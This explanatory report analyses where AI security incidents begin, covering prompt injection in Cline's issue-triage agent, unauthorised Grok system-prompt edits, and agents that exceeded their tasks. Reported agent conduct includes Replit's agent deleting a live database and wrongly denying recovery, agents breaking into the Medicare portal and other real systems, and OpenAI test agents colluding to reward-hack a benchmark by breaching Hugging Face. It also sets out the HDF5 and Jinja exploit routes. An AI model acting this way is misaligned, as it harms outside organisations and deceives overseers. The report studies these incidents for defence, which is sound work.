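Cline is a coding agent that developers can install from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of it. The incident probably began with text that an AI agent read.

According to the company's account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline added an automated job in December 2025 to sort GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests from users. The job ran Anthropic's Claude with access to a shell. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and so put text in front of an agent that could run commands. An injection here could execute code, whereas EchoLeak had exposed data that Copilot could read.

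The sorting job couldn't change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly job that released new versions. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could tamper with files that the release job would later load, and the release job had access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline did not act on the report until he made it public on 9 February. The company then removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Eight days later, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers.

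The altered version was available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Rizwan says the package contained no malicious code and nobody took user data. Someone with the same access could have delivered something much worse.

How the publisher obtained the token is less certain. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have got from an issue to the credentials, but presents no records showing that this attacker did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the injection. Khan says he tested his attack on a copy of Cline's repository, not the original.

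The npm registry's records show a package published with a valid token, so an analyst who relied on them alone would classify the event as credential theft. If the analyst also accepted the probable attack route, they would trace the event back to a GitHub issue and list the shell access, the shared cache and the surviving token as weaknesses that enabled it.

### How often injection works in tests

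Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an agent follows the planted instructions. The rate varies widely with the agent and the attacker. In August 2025, Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, and reported a rate of 23.6% without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November it reported about 1% for browser use with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5.

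An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an 11.2% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a roughly 70% chance (1 − 0.888^10) of succeeding at least once. Attempts against the same agent are rarely independent, so the actual chance could be lower if a safeguard that blocks one attempt also blocks similar ones, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested this second possibility on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to hold attack success rates close to zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows how it works and has time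 to work on it.

Another approach limits what a successful injection can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that plans an agent's tool calls from the user's request alone. Code outside the model then tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers that the rules forbid. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It works best when the user's request determines the steps in advance. An agent that must read a web page before deciding what to do next is harder to protect this way.

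All of these figures come from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models involved.

### Changes to the system prompt

The company that runs an assistant can change how it behaves by editing a few sentences in its system prompt. In 2025, such edits caused three public incidents at xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers questions from users of the social network X.

In February, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the line without asking for confirmation, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had circumvented its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.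 The company promised to publish its system prompts and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The July incident was the company's own mistake. Grok posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. xAI attributed them to an update to code that fed the bot. The update restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and was live for 16 hours. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

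The May change meets the definition of a cybersecurity incident that NIST uses, because someone altered an information system without authority. The July update is harder to classify because xAI's own staff deployed it.

In these cases, it is also debatable whether the system prompt counts as application code. It is text, but companies often keep it in the same repository as their code and review it in the same way. A reviewer can spot a suspicious instruction by reading a changed prompt, which isn't possible with changed weights. Predicting the instruction's effect is harder. The instructions restored in July look like a request for blunt humour, and a reviewer would have needed to run the model on many real posts to find out their effect.

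### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can also cause an incident when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

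The freeze existed only as text in the Replit agent's context. The agent's account could still change the database, so no software control blocked the deletion. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

In August 2026, an AI assistant booking gym classes for a consumer in Australia changed the booking system to reserve places further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the public on cyber security, calls this specification gaming, meaning that the agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended (ASD, 2026). The user wanted a place in the class but had not said that other people's places were off limits.

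The most prominent case of this kind was also in Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The agent had been researching public spending on medicine. This could be the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

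The portal normally serves aggregate figures to researchers. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent first used it normally, then broke in after it was denied certain information. In a later email to the government, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI said the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

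Accounts differ on what the agent did elsewhere. Marles said in September that its contact with three other government websites appeared entirely normal. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, whose timeline draws on documents tabled in parliament in November, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's.

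The portal's operator, Services Australia, did not notice the intrusion, which happened early on 19 June. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia's public tip-off address on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. Staff first saw the email about 35 hours later.

The agent got in without an account or password, so the portal's records would have contained, at most, requests to a public web page. For Services Australia, the incident was an intrusion through a flaw in old web software, but for OpenAI it began with the runtime behaviour of its own agent.

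OpenAI told ITPro that the activity happened during an internal evaluation, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The agent harmed a live government system, but the case does not show how often a deployed assistant would do the same. The Replit and gym cases are better evidence about deployed products, though two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

### Evidence from security tests

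Two organisations have published detailed reports on agents that attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. Testers give an agent a hostile task and often remove its safeguards, so these results do not describe normal use. However, they contain a complete record of what the agent did and wrote at each step, which most production cases lack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems during a test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all. The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to find hidden text. Their prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines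 were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

| Model | What happened | What the model did when signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name, extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | Its reasoning acknowledged in all four runs that the system was real, but it continued |
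| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It published a malicious Python package, which ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from one company to go further | Its reasoning considered the possibility, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model (one run) | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

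The agents used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the activity. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate depends on the scenarios and on how many of them happened to put a real system within reach. Anthropic also warns against using the table to compare models, because each model had a different exercise. The newest model's results therefore only suggest an improvement.

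OpenAI has described a similar mistake in external tests, where a misconfigured environment let its models reach the public internet. Meta also reported that one of its models had hacked another company after a test accidentally gave it internet access.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access in a cybersecurity challenge. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the challenge, using seven models on two simulated networks. The testers had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers from a research system. Investigators later found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs.

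In the most serious sequence, an agent under test proposed malicious code to a public open-source project, then created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The same agent sent harmful files to real people and attempted prompt injection by planting instructions where it expected other AI coding tools to read them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

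Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining 44 runs had none. The independence assumption fails here because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity and because separate runs influenced one another. That agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts.

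The test was partly at fault. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt implied that the challenge could not be solved within its intended limits, which may have pushed the agents towards outside targets. But agents also went beyond those limits in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone because earlier models had not seemed to need such a rule.

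### Are these permission failures?

Many security engineers would say that these incidents don't need a new category. Cline gave shell access to a program that read text from strangers. Replit let an experimental tool write to a live database. Anthropic and Irregular left a network connection open. On this view, the incidents happened because the models had access they should never have had.

The people involved partly agree. Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and environment around the model. Rizwan writes that Cline's arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The repairs also support this view, since none of them required a better model. Cline removed the agent's job and its long-lived npm tokens, Replit separated its databases, and AISI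 is adding finer controls on internet access.

The permission mattered only because nobody could predict what the agent would do with it. A fixed script that sorts issues by keyword could run with the same shell access and shared cache for years, and an issue's title would never make it execute a command. AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. The testers had judged that risk acceptable with earlier models, but the access became dangerous when newer models began to use it in other ways.

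AISI's results give this reply some support. All 122 runs had open internet access, but only ten produced unsanctioned actions, so access alone can't explain why those ten differed from the other 112. Blocking the connection would still have prevented all 19 actions, whatever the models wrote. In the terms used for the refund theft, the agent's behaviour was the origin and the open connection was the enabling weakness.

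Andrew Kay, of the security company Illumio, divides the gym case in much the same way. He told Information Age that the user's goal triggered the incident, the AI's autonomy accelerated it, and the gym's broken authorisation was the vulnerability. That vulnerability belonged to neither the user nor the assistant's maker. The Medicare portal had a similar flaw, which OpenAI could not have fixed by changing its agent's permissions on OpenAI's own systems.

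The objection is strongest where an operator can remove a permission and the agent can still do its task. A job that sorts issues doesn't need a shell, and a coding agent can build an application on a copy of the data. The objection is weaker for an agent that has to search the open web, because the access that let OpenAI's agent read published health statistics also let it reach the server behind them.

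## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, traced from both sides

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems by uploading a dataset. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers all published detailed accounts, which together cover both sides of the incident.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. On 27 July, it published a longer reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary. OpenAI released its technical report on 26 August.

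On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

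### The course of the incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent is given a vulnerability in a program and must build a working attack that uses it. The agent proves that the attack works by retrieving a flag, a piece of data that the program protects. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release, did most of the attacking. A version of the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards played a smaller part.

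The agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied them with software packages.

| Date (UTC) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a request for a missing file in the package service, the start of an improvised message board | |
| 27 June | An alert shows agents scanning the internal network; staff let the test continue | |
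| 4–7 July | The package service fails; staff find that agents have taken it over, rebuild it and resume testing | |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet, start a new message board and take over an outside computer | |
| 10 July | An agent posts 14 leaked Hugging Face user tokens on the board | |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack | At 04:38, a server returns its own secrets; at 16:07, it runs an agent's command |
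| 13 July | | Staff cut off the agents, whose last recorded action is at 14:14 |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads staff to stop the tests and find the link to Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | The company announces that its models were responsible | |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, beginning at 02:28 on 9 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts about 4,900 of them on 9 and 10 July, before the first successful dataset attack, and 7,677 on 11 July. The total therefore includes the preparations as well as the commands that ran on Hugging Face's servers. The agents were inside for about 58 hours, counting from the first stolen secrets to the last recovered action.

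### From an uploaded dataset to running code

Hugging Face hosts datasets as well as models. Its dataset server can return the first rows of a dataset on request, so it has to open files that strangers have uploaded. Both attacks exploited the software that loads those files.

The first used HDF5, a format for storing large arrays of data. An HDF5 file normally contains its own data, but a documented feature called external storage lets it refer to data in another file. An agent uploaded a valid HDF5 file that referred to a file on Hugging Face's server. That file lists the running program's settings, including its passwords and keys. The server followed the reference and returned the file's contents as if they were rows of the dataset. Hugging Face restricted where a dataset could load data from, but according to noze the restriction covered remote addresses and not paths on the server's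 own disk.

This attack read files but did not run any of the agent's code. Hugging Face's first disclosure described both attacks as code execution, and the later timeline corrected that. In *When an HDF5 file points outside itself*, Gerd Heber (2026), executive director of the HDF Group, which maintains the format, writes that external storage worked as documented. Hugging Face fixed the problem in its own software, without an update to the HDF5 library. Heber still sees a problem, because services that open untrusted files may not expect a file to point to data outside itself. He recommends that they reject external storage unless they need it, and wants HDF5 to have a mode for untrusted files that denies access outside the file by default.

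The second attack came about eleven and a half hours later. A dataset's configuration can describe where its pieces are stored, and Hugging Face's loader accepted templates in that description. An agent put a Jinja expression in one of these templates, and the loader evaluated it without a sandbox. The expression could therefore run commands on the server, much as a malicious chat template in a model file can. The first attack had exposed the server program's source code, which could have helped the agents find this flaw.

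Both attacks targeted the program that opened the datasets, as a hostile pickle file does. Neither was data poisoning, because no model was trained on them.

The agents then collected credentials. A compromised server could obtain temporary keys from the cloud provider and read other secrets stored in its cluster, the group of servers it belonged to. One stolen credential belonged to a connector that several clusters shared. According to noze, someone had mistakenly given the connector's account full administrative rights. OpenAI says the agents went from the first command on one server to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

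The agents controlled the servers through public services, including Hugging Face itself. A script on each hijacked server checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset, so some of the attack traffic ran between Hugging Face's servers and its own website.

### What the agents reached

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. The agents also read records of search queries on the dataset server. The company found no changes to public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its published packages and container images were clean.

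The agents went further into the company's internal systems. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for cloud accounts, the internal network and the staff messaging system.

The accounts disagree about whether agents changed Hugging Face's source code. noze reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes or branches in it. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository, proposed the change for review and triggered an automated job. Nobody merged the change, and the branch no longer exists, so Hugging Face may have counted only changes that remained.

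### Why the agents attacked another company

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI likewise describes the attack as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as designed. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Comparing the two groups task by task gives:

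(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more time to work.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, and they hoped Hugging Face's data would show how to get past that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

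About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined. In their reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task, but also mentioned helping their "peers". One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, although nobody had given it authority over them. The way the agents influenced each other resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from other agents in the same test, not an outsider.

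Training probably contributed. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. That model had also trained while agents were using the earlier message board.

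The test setup also mattered. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave its models the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its commercial coding agent, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. If this result holds, the incident is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

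Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The intrusion was still a security incident, because the agents were not authorized to enter Hugging Face's systems.

### Detection and reconstruction

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security telemetry and pick out alerts that deserve attention. Its first disclosure credits this system with connecting several signals and revealing the intrusion. The later timeline is more critical, according to noze. Several monitoring tools produced alerts during the attack, including the one that watches running programs and the one that collects logs centrally. But the alerts had too low a priority, and nobody connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late. The agents stole the first secrets early on a Saturday,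 and staff cut them off on Monday.

The logs were also hard to read because the agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. An ordinary search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding and applying the agents' key. It reconstructed the sequence of actions largely from logs it retrieved from the outside computer while stopping the attack, and its own platform logs helped confirm it.

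Staff used AI models to analyse these records in hours, a job that Hugging Face would normally have expected to take days. Commercial models refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers. This also meant that the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

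OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and the company's own report. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced the network scanning to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After the 4 July failure, responders discovered that agents had gained administrative control of the package service. The responders rebuilt the service, but incident response leaders did not understand the importance of the message board. Agents regained internet access within a day after testing resumed.

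On 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual requests from accounts belonging to the package service, where agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The alert did not concern Hugging Face, but it led responders to begin shutting down the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day, nine days after the first theft, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. This overlap suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

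OpenAI now uses automatic monitors to check its agents' written reasoning, and says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is a judgement in hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did to the alert on 27 June.

Hugging Face closed both routes through its dataset loader, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. It tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters and, according to noze, stopped programs there from requesting the cloud provider's temporary keys. Severe alerts now reach staff within minutes, any day of the week.

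### Two readings of where it began

The origin depends on which company's system an investigator examines.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Datasets that the agents uploaded | The behaviour of agents during a test |
| Enabling weakness | A loader that followed outside references and ran templates as code; a connector with excessive rights | A flaw in the package service; reduced safeguards; earlier alerts that did not stop the tests |
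| Place of harm | Production servers, credentials, private code and five customer datasets | Mainly Hugging Face's systems; also OpenAI's research infrastructure |

The datasets are a better candidate for the origin of the attack on Hugging Face than the leaked user tokens. An investigator could argue for the tokens because the agents relied on other people's accounts, and OpenAI has found no evidence that they managed to create their own. But any registered user can upload a dataset, so the tokens did not give the agents the special access that an engineer's stolen password would have.

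Hugging Face calls the data-processing pipeline the place "where AI platforms are uniquely exposed" and wants defenders to treat datasets and models as a main target for attackers. The agents targeted Hugging Face because they guessed that it held material about their test, and a reviewer could not have predicted this from Hugging Face's code. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI regards the incident as a failure of alignment (how well its models' behaviour matches what it intends) as much as of security.

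Others see a familiar kind of break-in. According to noze, the serious damage came from badly managed identities, above all the connector with excessive rights. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly says that exposed service credentials enabled most of the intrusion once the agents could run code. A human attacker could have used the same flaws, as Hugging Face acknowledges in a passage that Willison (2026) discusses, though more slowly. This reading explains how access to one server grew into control of several clusters, and why the repairs should also work against people. It doesn't explain why agents working on a benchmark attacked a company that had no part in running it.

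The two dataset attacks fit the second reading to different degrees. Running an untrusted template as code is a well-known programming error that reviewers and static analysis tools check for. The HDF5 attack used a feature that worked as documented, so to catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to know about the feature and realise that strangers could use it. In both cases, though, the fix was a change to Hugging Face's code.

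Fixing the loader would have stopped both attacks, but the agents might still have found another way in, since they had already developed a separate technique for reading small parts of a server's memory. Better-behaved agents would not have attacked Hugging Face, but another attacker could still have exploited the flaws.

The case also fits poorly with claims about production AI systems, because Hugging Face's production dataset server processed files rather than running a model, and OpenAI's agents were in a test. If each company reported the break-in to an incident database according to where it began in its own systems, the database could list it twice, once as a malicious upload and once as a misbehaving agent.

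## Where recorded incidents began

The available records do not show that most AI security incidents begin in data, model files or runtime behaviour, or that most begin in application code. In the largest survey, the most common causes were compromised connections to other software and badly configured cloud services. The other records either contain few incidents or count something other than incidents.

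### Two claims that are easy to confuse

An incident can begin outside the application code without beginning in the data, the weights or the model's behaviour. Suppose an engineer at the coffee company leaves a cloud storage folder open to the internet, and a stranger downloads the support conversations that the company used for fine-tuning. A code review would not have caught this, because the engineer changed the setting in the cloud provider's control panel. But nobody planted anything in the data, and the assistant behaved normally.

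Origins therefore fall into three groups:

| Group | What belongs to it | An example at the coffee company |
|---|---|---|
| AI components | Datasets, weights, model files, text in the model's context and the behaviour of the running model | A ticket with a planted instruction |
| Application code | The software the company wrote around the model | A bug that shows one customer another customer's conversation |
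| Surroundings | Accounts, permissions, cloud settings and software from other organisations | The open storage folder |

Incidents that begin outside both the application code and the AI components support the claim that application code is often not the origin, but they also count against the claim that AI components usually are.

### What breached organisations told IBM

IBM (2026) reported that more than 20% of the organisations in its 2026 study of data breaches had a breach that targeted an AI model or application. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, puts the figure at 21%, up from 13% a year earlier. The Ponemon Institute carries out the annual study, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. The 2026 study covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data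 Breach Report* (2026), the study relies on interviews and spans 16 countries and 17 industries.

The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and cloud misconfigurations, at 27% each. Since 21% of 602 is about 126 organisations, each cause applied to about 34 of them. Even if these organisations were a random sample, the margin of error would be wide:

1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 126) ≈ 0.078

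The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 35%.

The two most common causes may not account for most of the breaches. Between 27% and 54% of the affected organisations named at least one of them, depending on how many named both, so between 46% and 73% named neither.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in an organisation's wider systems rather than flaws in a particular model. Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means* (2026) goes further and claims that weaknesses in the models rarely caused the incidents, but the two 27% figures don't establish that.

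IBM's article gives the average cost of breaches involving attacks on the models themselves, but not how common those attacks are. Breaches involving model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, cost 6.07 million dollars on average, and those involving prompt injection cost 5.89 million. Baker Donelson also lists data poisoning among the most expensive types.

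IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives shares of incidents by origin. It covered 600 organisations, about 78 of which reported a breach of an AI model or application.

| Type of attack, 2025 study | Share of affected organisations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise, including apps, APIs and plug-ins | 30% | 23 |
| Model inversion | 24% | 19 |
| Model evasion (manipulating inputs to make a model misbehave) | 21% | 16 |
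| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 |

The shares add up to 107% because organisations could choose more than one category. If every affected organisation chose at least one of the five, the 70% that did not choose supply chain compromise must have reported an attack on a model or its data. The shares for the other four categories add up to 77%, so between 70% and 77% would have reported at least one such attack. If some organisations chose none of the five, the figure could be as low as 24%.

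The 2025 results may therefore support the claim, although the 2026 results seem to contradict it. Part of the difference could come from the questionnaire, since a new answer option can change the ranking even if attackers behave the same way. Cloud misconfiguration shares first place in 2026 but does not appear among the five types in 2025.

The labels are also uncertain. About 12 organisations reported data poisoning in 2025, whereas the laboratory studies of poisoned training data described no confirmed production case. IBM does not name the 12 or explain how they discovered the poisoning. Some may have meant planted documents in a retrieval index, which many people also call data poisoning. A respondent might also describe any private information in a chatbot's reply as model inversion, even if the application code had put the wrong customer's record in the context.

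Cloud misconfigurations may also rank high partly because of how the study defines an AI-related breach. IBM describes it as an attack on AI models or applications, but Baker Donelson's definition includes the compromise of AI infrastructure. Under the broader definition, the theft from the coffee company's open storage folder might count, even though the thief never used the assistant.

In 2025, 48% of the affected organisations said the AI came from an outside vendor, either as an online service or installed on their own premises. Another 26% used open-source AI, and the remaining 26% had trained their own. The customer's developers would not have written most of the software in a vendor's product, so a flaw in that software is outside the customer's application code, although it is in the vendor's.

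### Missing access controls

IBM reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls in 2026. The figure in the previous study was 97% (IBM, 2025).

Missing controls are an enabling weakness, and they are compatible with an incident that begins in any of the three groups. An intruder with a stolen password and a customer with a planted ticket could both take advantage of an assistant that has access to too much. The figure also needs a comparison with organisations whose AI systems nobody breached. IBM says that only 40% of organisations in the 2026 study used access controls on AI models and data, so about 60% did not. If the two questions measure the same thing, the share without controls among the other organisations is:

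(0.60 − 0.21 × 0.92) / 0.79 ≈ 0.51

A gap between 92% and 51% suggests that access controls help but doesn't prove it, because organisations that neglect them probably neglect other precautions too.

The study also covers "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. Baker Donelson reports that 43% of organisations had incidents involving shadow AI in 2026, up from 20% in 2025. One can begin when an employee pastes customer records into an unapproved chatbot. The employer wrote no code for that chatbot, and the model may work as its developer intended.

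Every organization in the study had already suffered a data breach, so the 21% is not the share of all companies or AI systems that suffer one. A study of data breaches also excludes incidents in which nobody gains access to data, such as the change to Grok's system prompt that made it bring up South African politics.

### A collection of 32 incidents

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) built a database of 32 real incidents from existing reports and newly collected cases, and examined the attackers' goals, the causes and possible remedies. Many of the incidents resulted from failure to follow established security and privacy practices. They suggest that access control may provide some protection against direct attacks on AI, but they found little research on what good practice would be for such attacks.

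Their finding matches IBM's on access controls and has the same limitation. Neglecting good practice leaves a company open to attack, but it doesn't show whether the attacker used a poisoned file, a planted document or a stolen account. Grosse and colleagues also say that published reports often omit crucial information about the company and its AI system. The sample has 32 cases, so moving three from one category to another changes each category's share by more than nine percentage points.

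### What developers report

Developers discuss far more problems than incident databases record. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from GitHub projects linked to its models. They trained a classifier that identified 312,868 of these as security discussions, then read a sample of 753 and labelled the problems in each. A discussion could receive several labels, so the totals count labels rather than discussions or incidents.

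They grouped the labels into four themes: System and Software (945), External Tools and Ecosystem (339), Model (164) and Data (77). On these figures, software problems outnumber model and data problems combined by almost four to one.

The ratio depends heavily on the grouping. The largest category within System and Software, with 325 labels, covers incompatibilities that cause crashes or instability, such as a program that fails on an unrecognised file type. Nguyen and colleagues include accidental threats to availability in their definition of security, but many security teams would treat such a crash as an ordinary bug. The theme also includes deployment settings, which are not code. Rearranging their categories to separate code from its surroundings gives a different order:

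| Group | Categories and number of labels | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Dependencies 201, deployment and infrastructure 182, external services 138 | 521 | 34% |
| Program code | Code execution 229, memory and resources 162, communication 47 | 438 | 29% |
| Runtime incompatibility | Crashes and instability | 325 | 21% |
| Model and data | Model output 101, model input 63, exposed data 48, data integrity 29 | 241 | 16% |

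The largest group of recorded incidents now begins in the environment around the model. One example, which involved no altered model or programming error, came from a startup option in ComfyUI, a program for generating images. A developer warned that people had used the option without understanding it and exposed more than 1,000 installations to the public internet.

The code execution category also contains 85 reports of unsafe deserialization, the weakness that lets a pickle file run commands. Moving these reports to the model and data group would raise that group to 326 labels, or 21%, and lower program code to 353, or 23%. Either classification is reasonable, because an attack would originate in a hostile file, but most developers who complain about pickle are describing a weakness in a program and have not encountered such a file.

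Nguyen and colleagues think the predominance of software problems probably reflects development practice in general. But the discussions come from open-source projects, and people use GitHub mainly to discuss code. They are also more likely to report a crash that produces an error message than a backdoored model, which can answer normally for months. Of the solutions in the sample, 369 concerned systems and software and only six concerned data, so a developer worried about training data would have found little practical advice.

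### Who places the risk where

AI Sweden and Hugging Face both say that the special risk of AI systems lies in data and models. The July intrusion supports this, since it began on Hugging Face's side with uploaded datasets. Most of the other evidence consists of explanations of why an attack is possible or laboratory demonstrations of one. For example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix because of the way language models process text. The argument is strong, but it includes no estimate of how many incidents this weakness causes.

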